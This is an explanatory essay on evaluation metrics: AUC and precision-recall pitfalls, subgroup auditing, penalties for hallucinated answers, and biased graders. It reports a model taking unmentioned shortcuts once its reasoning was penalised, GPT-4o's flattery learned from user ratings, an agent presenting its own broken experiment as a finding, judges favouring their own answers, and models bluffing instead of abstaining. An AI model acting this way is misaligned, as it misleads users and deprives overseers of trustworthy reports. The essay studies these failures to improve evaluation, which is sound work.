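| AUC | No | None, because it also compares people across groups |
| Odds ratio | No | None in general |

Combining scores from different groups can give different results depending on how the groups are weighted. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, point out that accuracy is a plain average over cases, while the positive predictive value is a ratio of two sums. If 9 of 10 flags are correct in one group and 10 of 90 in another, the simple average of the two rates is 51 percent, but only 19 percent of all the flags are correct. The overall positive predictive value weights each group by its number of flags, so the weights can differ between two models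 tested on the same people.

Medical researchers often use the odds ratio to compare treatments. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an example in which the odds ratio for a whole population lies outside the range of the odds ratios for women and men.

For two groups, a and b, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) breaks the AUC into four parts:

AUC = p_a n_a A_aa + p_b n_b A_bb + p_a n_b A_ab + p_b n_a A_ba

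Here p is a group's share of the people with the outcome, and n is its share of the people without it. A_ab is the chance that a person from group a with the outcome scores higher than a person from group b without it. The last two terms compare people across groups, so they can't be derived from figures calculated within each group.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, show how much these terms can matter (AUROC is another abbreviation for the AUC). Their construction works for three hospitals of equal size, where half the patients at each are ill:

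| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of every ill patient | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Score of every healthy patient | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Within each hospital the AUC is a perfect 1. When the three hospitals are pooled equally, there are nine equally likely pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in only six, so the AUC drops to 0.67. A rival score with an AUC of 0.71 in every hospital and every mixture would do worse than the first score in each hospital and in any mixture of two, where the first score's AUC is at least 0.75. But the rival would do better when all three are pooled equally. An auditor could check every hospital and every pair of hospitals without discovering this.

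Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be wrong, using 11,019 answers from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better on each task in the test data but worse on some mixture of the tasks. Some of those mixtures may never arise in practice. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every task.

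Whether to pool depends on how people will use the ranking. If one nurse serves all three hospitals from a single list, comparisons between hospitals matter, so the pooled AUC is relevant. If each hospital has its own nurse, the AUC within each hospital is more useful.

Even then, equal AUCs don't guarantee equal treatment. With a shared cut-off of 7, the first score would flag every patient in hospitals 2 and 3 and miss every ill patient in hospital 1, even though the AUC gap between the hospitals is zero. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUC gap as its main fairness metric because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It acknowledges that a complete clinical assessment would also need each group's error rates and predictive values at realistic cut-offs.

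### Precision-recall curves

Many researchers recommend a different summary for rare outcomes, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is the share of true cases the model finds. The recommendation seems sensible given the child-welfare audit, where the AUC did not show the model's precision.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it is wrong as a general rule and can be unfair to groups in which the outcome is less common. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

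AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen person with the outcome, FPR(t) is the share of people without the outcome who score above t, and F(t) is the share of all people who score above t. E is the average over people with the outcome, and p is the base rate. Apart from the base rate, which is the same for every model tested on the same data, the only difference is the division by F(t). F(t) is small when t is high, because few people score above it, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more.

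Suppose a model ranks ten patients, and the two who are ill come second and last. A developer can move either of them up one place:

| Ranks of the two ill patients | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Both changes raise the AUC equally, but the change at the top raises the precision-recall area (calculated in the usual way, as average precision) over 20 times as much as the other. People from a group with a low base rate tend to have low scores, so a developer who uses the precision-recall area has little reason to correct errors about them. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated for that group and its base rate is low enough, the correction that raises the precision-recall area most will almost certainly involve only members of the other group.

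They also simulated developers choosing between models for two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 percent. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Choosing by precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic simulation it made the ranking worse for the other group. On four real datasets, precision-recall area favoured the higher-rate group more than AUC did when the groups' base rates differed more, but the results were mixed when the rates were similar.

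This is a good reason not to choose models by the area under the precision-recall curve when fairness between groups matters. Precision still matters to an agency that can visit only the top 5 percent of its list, but the agency can report precision at that cut-off directly, without averaging over cut-offs it will never use.

### Splitting results into groups

Splitting a misleading total into groups can reveal the errors it hides, but it's hard to know which groups to look at. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87 percent and its AUC about 0.86, yet it found only 47 percent of the enlarged hearts. The detection rate was similar for men (48 percent) and women (46 percent). But when the researchers had a program sort the images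 into 15 clusters, the rate ranged from 10 to 98 percent. Many clusters reflected how the X-ray was taken, or whether tubes and other devices were visible.

Those extremes arise partly because the program used the model's predictions to form the clusters. In the cluster with 98 percent detection, the model had classified almost every image as positive, including 98 percent of those with normal hearts. The clusters are useful for deciding which images a radiologist should inspect, but they aren't comparable to groups that an auditor defines in advance.

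Small groups also produce noisy figures. In *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a model that predicts hospital deaths detected 80.5 percent of deaths among Black patients. That was 33 of only 41 deaths, so a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 90 percent. The paper also splits patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance together, and finds error rates that are not visible in the broader figures. But in a subgroup with ten deaths, one more miss lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

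Testing more groups makes it more likely that one of them will show a disparity by chance. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5 percent significance level and the model treats them all equally, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" disparity. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, checked for this in two published models, one for bleeding linked to antidepressants and one for stroke. Combining race and gender produced larger gaps than looking at either alone, but most were about as large as they would expect from assigning people to groups at random.

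Testing many subgroups lets both critics and vendors report results selectively. If a system is tested on 20 groups, a critic can publish only the worst result, while a vendor can publish the 19 that look fine. A vendor can also split the data so finely that no gap is statistically significant, then report that it found no bias. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that auditors report how large a gap their test could have detected and how they adjusted for many comparisons.

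### What to report together

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four reports as essential: the AUC; a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred; a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome; and a measure of practical usefulness such as net benefit.

Net benefit puts correct and wrong flags on the same scale:

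net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people

The weight w is the harm of one wrong flag relative to the benefit of one correct flag. The child-welfare model makes 4,781 wrong flags and 219 correct ones, or about 22 to 1. Its flags therefore do more good than harm only if the benefit of one correct flag outweighs the harm of about 22 wrong ones. That might be true if a flag leads to a friendly phone call and false if it leads to a police visit, but the AUC doesn't account for this difference.

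Eticas recommended that caseworkers see the detection rate instead of the AUC. That would be an improvement, but a model can detect every case by flagging every child, so caseworkers also need to know how many children it flags and how many of those flags are correct. One sentence could tell them all of this: "The model flags 5 in every 100 children, 4 in every 100 flagged children have the outcome, and the model misses 27 in every 100 children who have the outcome."

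Auditors should report the same figures for each group, with the underlying counts and confidence intervals, and choose the groups before seeing the results. For very small groups, *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) proposes estimates that also use data from other groups, which makes them steadier but more dependent on assumptions.

Reading individual files is sometimes better than relying on a summary score. Barcelona's data contained only 285 records for non-binary candidates, about 10 of which led to a shortlisting, so Galdón-Clavell rightly treats the low rate as indicative. An auditor could read 285 files in a few days, but they wouldn't explain why the agency had discarded half of these candidates, because its analysts kept no record of their reasons.

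## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Unlike net benefit, which penalizes every wrong flag, most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

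### Why a guess never lowers the score

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and even a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday raises it. This is true of any model that remains unsure of the answer, including one that can search the web.

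Two hypothetical models can reliably answer the same 50 questions on a 100-question test. Model A abstains on the other 50, while Model B guesses on them and gets 5 right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 10 |

Model B has higher accuracy even though it contains no knowledge that model A lacks, and it gives users 45 false answers that look just like the true ones.

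### How large the penalty should be

If an error costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that threshold t. Rearranging gives the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence:

L = t / (1 − t)

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent, and 9 points at 90 percent. (The 2025 paper misprints the second of these penalties as 2.) Model B's guesses were right 10 percent of the time, so any penalty above one ninth of a point would put model A ahead. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. Some Indian national exams subtract marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

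The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error could do. Misreading an acronym is usually harmless, but misstating how many people a lift can carry might kill somebody. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, proposes an "open rubric" that states the penalty in each question. A good model should then guess when there is no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises.

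### Proper scoring rules

A penalty tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. A test can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but then it needs a scoring rule that doesn't encourage the model to exaggerate. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

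The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by setting q equal to p. Someone who is 70 percent sure of rain expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, where lower is better. If the rule used the absolute difference between q and y instead of the squared difference, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and the certain one 0.30, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate.

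The Brier score by itself doesn't measure knowledge. A model could get every question wrong, attach a confidence of 0 percent to each answer and still receive a perfect score. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues make a similar complaint about that calibration error.

Varying the penalty solves this problem. Suppose a test gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as the penalty above. If a model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, its average score across all values of t from 0 to 1 is

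½ × [1 + y − (q − y)²]

where y is now 1 if its answer is right. The model gains by knowing more, through y, and by judging its own confidence accurately, through the Brier score.

### How leading benchmarks grade "I don't know"

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks, including the ones behind two popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, among them Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench, and the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro. In SWE-bench, models have to repair software, and a model that admits it can't find the fault scores the same as one that makes a bad repair.

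The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions reserve 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. (Model judges also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which gives models another reason to bluff.)

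Ten tests is a small sample, and it leaves out exceptions such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. But the ten include many of the tests that OpenAI and Google use to present new models, so their scoring rules probably matter more than those of obscure benchmarks.

### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible. But companies often report only a model's accuracy on the benchmark.

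OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, uses SimpleQA to compare a small version of GPT-5 with an older model, o4-mini. Kalai's team later ran a similar comparison twice, once with the ordinary questions and once with an instruction to always make a best guess:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-5, blog post | 22% | 26% | 52% |
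| o4-mini, blog post | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Small GPT-5, later run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, later run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Small GPT-5, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy in both ordinary comparisons, despite making about three times as many errors. If each error loses one point, the blog post's figures give scores of −4 for the small GPT-5 and −51 for o4-mini. Both are lower than the zero that a program would score by never answering.

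When both models had to guess, the small GPT-5 scored slightly higher, so o4-mini's lead seems to have come from guessing rather than knowledge. Telling the small GPT-5 to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9 percent of its extra guesses were right, close to model B's rate in the invented example.

### A repair that accuracy counts as damage

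Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The table gives results before and after this check, with the wrong answers worked out from the two published scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Score with one point off per error |
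|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

This is a clean substitution test because the answers are the same and only the scoring rule differs. The check lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected it, even though it raised all four models' scores when the scoring rule included a penalty.

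When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the questions, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The result at zero is less meaningful because abstaining would have been pointless without a penalty, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

### Tests that subtract points for errors

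Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test with a penalty in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of only 36 percent but came first with a score of 4.8, because it answered about 31 percent of the questions wrong, compared with about 49 percent for GPT-5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

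Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company had removed questions that were too easy, so the actual improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and its score implies that it was wrong on about 22 percent of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59 percent and wrong on about 5 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon only if each wrong answer were penalized by less than about half a point, a penalty that might suit someone who checks every answer anyway.

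A one-point penalty doesn't stop a knowledgeable model from winning by guessing. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in the original version of the benchmark with a hallucination rate of 88 percent. This means that it gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the questions it failed to get right, and rarely admitted that it didn't know.

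The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since it isn't among the top three by score.

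Other tests penalize errors. Anthropic has reported a "net score" for its models that also subtracts one point per error. In a test of legal work built from tasks by the legal AI company Harvey, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

The scoring rule can't fully explain why models make things up, because they do it before anyone grades their answers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true.

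The proof relates the errors a model makes in writing to the errors it makes in judging. A model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also judge which sentences are valid, by accepting those above a certain probability. If its probabilities fit the training text reasonably well, the rate at which it writes errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges sentences. A good model seldom misjudges spelling, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can't tell a true one from a false one unless it has seen the date.

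The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but claims that scoring helps them persist through later training, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and finished models. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper tests it directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses points for errors, and compare how often they guess. Comparing the small GPT-5 with o4-mini can't replace this test, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

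### The cost of refusing

A penalty can also make a model too cautious. The consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 10 points, and users would have wanted the answers that were lost. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model refusing every question would have come fourth out of 36 in their first ranking, though no model attempted fewer than 42 percent of the questions.

Part of the difficulty is that three categories are too few. In AA-Omniscience, a model that answers "25" when the exact figure is 24.8 gets zero, the same as for refusing, although many users would be happy with 25. Similarly, someone who asks for a birthday might find "some time in autumn" useful.

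Open rubrics deal with the choice of penalty by telling the model the penalty, but people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly could still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question about medication. The models tested in 2026 didn't follow the stated penalties well. When an error cost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by not answering.

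### One penalty among many tests

OpenAI argues that even a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks themselves need new scoring rules. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in that direction. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

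But adding one such test to an average may not be enough. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and models A and B perform on each as they did in the invented example. If nine tests count only right answers and the tenth also subtracts a point per error, model B scores 5 points higher than model A on each of the nine and 40 points lower on the tenth, so it still leads the index by half a point. If two tests subtract a point per error, model A leads by 4 points.

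## Graders with biases of their own

A penalty for wrong answers works only if somebody can tell which answers are wrong. Developers can check birthdays against an answer key, but no key exists for medical advice, essays or online comments, so they rely on people, classifiers trained on people's labels, or model judges. If the grader consistently favours one kind of answer, those answers score higher, and a model trained on the scores learns to give more of them.

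### Toxicity scores and dialect

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that these classifiers often mistook African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, for abuse. Google's Perspective tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95 percent. Classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect.

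The bias came from the human labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. Testing a classifier against the original labels would have hidden many of its mistakes, as happened in the résumé experiment.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of using such labels to make a language model less toxic. They applied several common methods to GPT-2, an early model, including further training on text that a classifier had rated as harmless. The model produced less toxic text, so a developer who measured only toxicity would have seen an improvement. But it also got worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups, and it lost more ability there than with the English of White speakers.

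These experiments are dated. Many safety filters are now language models that apply a written policy, and they may handle dialect better than a classifier that reacts to single words. But a low overall error rate wouldn't prove that they do. If 5 percent of harmless messages are in the dialect, and a filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, its overall false positive rate is under 1.5 percent. A buyer could find the problem by writing the same harmless messages in both dialects and comparing how many the filter blocks in each.

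### How to measure a model judge's biases

Model judges are cheap and often agree with people. They also have well-known tendencies to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers.

Position bias is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from two equally good models. In 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times, 35 from each model. In 25 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 5 whichever comes second. A model whose answers always came first would win 60 percent of the comparisons. Averaging over both orders would give it 50 percent.

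In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether model judges gave the same verdict when the order of two answers was swapped, using pairs chosen to be similar. GPT-4 was consistent in 65 percent of cases and an early version of Claude in only 24 percent. To test for length bias, they took answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which added length but no information. The early Claude preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 9 percent. These models are obsolete, but the same tests can be run on any judge.

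Self-preference is harder to measure because a judge's own answer may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that got around this by using tasks with checkable answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, exactly one of two answers to each question is right. The judge wrote the right answer to 60 of them, and a rival model wrote the right answer to the other 40. The judge chooses its own answer 69 times, and 57 of those choices are correct. The evidence of bias is in its errors, because it rejects its own right answer in 3 cases out of 60, or 5 percent, but accepts its own wrong answer in 12 out of 40, or 30 percent.

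A judge may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it doesn't recognise the right answer, rather than because it favours its own work. If a judge does this on 12 of the 40 questions it got wrong, the experimenter can replace its 40 wrong answers with wrong answers from a third model. If the judge still picks 10 of them, only 2 of the original 12 errors look like self-preference.

*Who Judges Matters* cites findings that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Some of this research connects self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text, which would explain why hiding the author's name doesn't remove the bias completely. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming an answer's author can also bias a judge in either direction.

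A more practical test is whether a model recognises work that is better than its own. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

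A preference among Epoch's staff for their own style seems unlikely to fully explain their judgements of which work was better, because some of the models' mistakes have little to do with style. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in an earlier round. Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model that can't detect this problem in its own experiment would probably grade the experiment too highly.

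### When the final check shares the judge's bias

Developers often use one judge to improve a system and another to check the result. This helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) work out how much difference it makes. They studied recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly changes itself and keeps the changes that score well, but their result applies to any training with a biased judge.

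Let u be a system's true quality and b the judge's bias in its favour, for instance the extra points it gets for long answers. Leaving out random noise, the scores are:

judge's score = u + b

final check's score = u + λb

Here λ is the share of the judge's bias that the final check has in common with it. If λ is 0, the check has none of the bias. If it is 1, the check has all of it, as when a developer uses the same judge twice. Subtracting the score before training from the score after it gives:

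measured gain − true gain = λ × rise in b

Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot with a judge that likes long answers. The chatbot's answers become slightly better and much longer:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality (u) | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Judge's bias (b) | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Judge's score | 65 | 79 | 14 |
| Final check, λ = 0.8 | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Final check, λ = 0 | 60 | 64 | 4 |

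The check with a λ of 0.8 appears to confirm most of the judge's 14-point gain, but only 4 of the 14 points are real. If the chatbot had become 4 points worse, the same check would still have shown a 4-point gain.

A constant bias doesn't affect the measured gain, because it cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. But training tends to increase the bias by rewarding whatever the judge scores highly. If every change the developer keeps adds at least 2 points of bias and λ is 0.8, the measured gain after five changes will be at least 8 points too high.

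New test questions can show that a gain came from luck, but they don't remove a grader's bias. Chen and colleagues describe a system that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. By luck alone, it would keep about four of them, and its score would rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the random error. A test on new questions would show, on average, no gain. But if the grader of the new questions shares the first grader's bias toward long answers, it will also score longer answers higher.

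A judge from another company may have the same bias. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the proportion that exactly matched the correct answers stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

To estimate λ, the developer needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias. In the chatbot example, doctors might grade a sample of answers and find a gain of 4 points. The judge's 14 points would include 10 points of bias and the final check's 12 would include 8, so λ would be 0.8. This calculation assumes all three use the same scale. If the doctors are also somewhat impressed by long answers, their estimate of the gain will be too high.

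Even careful studies can use graders with a common origin. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a program from the accounting firm PwC that designs metrics for AI software, checking whether the metrics' scores agreed with separate labels of quality. On two of the three tasks, those labels came from a language model in the same family as the judge that produced the scores. The researchers sensibly rescored the results with models from two other families, but this can't rule out a bias that all three families share. The most convincing result is from the third task, which used scientific questions with an outside answer key. The correlation between scores and labels there was 0.72, and the program had its clearest advantage over its rivals, though with only 58 cases.

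### User approval and GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the rewards it used in training. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

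An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. The main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9:

| Weight of main signal and user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither grader has changed its mind about either reply, but training now favours flattery.

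OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

That trial was a weak check, for the reason Chen and colleagues give. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had used to train it. If users like flattery, they will reward it in training and again in the trial. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but not whether its replies were good for them.

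The ratings also come too early. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up and regret taking the advice months later, but the rating stays in the data. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people.

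People disagree about whether companies should train models on user ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It may make sense to use complaints to find bad replies without rewarding the model for praise, although a model could learn to avoid complaints by never disagreeing.

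It isn't certain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Its account includes no results from a copy of the model trained without the ratings.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. The first promise is probably more important, because it is hard to justify stopping a launch over testers' vague feelings. One simple test is to ask the same factual question twice, with the user hinting at opposite answers, and count it as flattery if the model agrees both times.

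### A penalty on words

A grader can also score what a model writes about its behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

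Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. If those signs track the real number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The run was small and separate from Google's products. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention them less.

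### Corrections for length

Evaluators usually correct for length statistically. They estimate how much the judge's choices depend on the difference in length between two answers, then calculate how often each model would have won if the lengths had been equal. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) tested this by telling one model to be brief or wordy. Its win rate against a fixed opponent ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after it.

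This is a large improvement for such a simple method, but the correction can go wrong when the extra length is useful. If one chatbot warns patients about a dangerous drug interaction and another doesn't, the correction may remove part of the first one's deserved advantage. It also adjusts only for length, so a model can still learn to win with confident phrasing or compliments without using more words.

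### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority or the middle score. If five judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, from factual errors to breaches of privacy. Scores ran from 0 to 1. The system took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and classified an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4.

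One judge's scores for social harm were 2.08 times the panel's average, and another's scores for factual and other informational harm were 0.40 times the average. Taking the median limits the effect of a single outlying judge. If four judges score an answer at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and the fifth at 0.9, the median is 0.2, whereas the mean is 0.34. But if three of the five share a bias, the median will be one of their scores.

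The panel also had an avoidable weakness, because one of its five judges, Ministral-14B, had written all the answers. It was also one of the two judges that most often supplied the median. This doesn't prove that it graded its own answers leniently, but Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa could check by replacing it with an outside model and counting how many answers change category.

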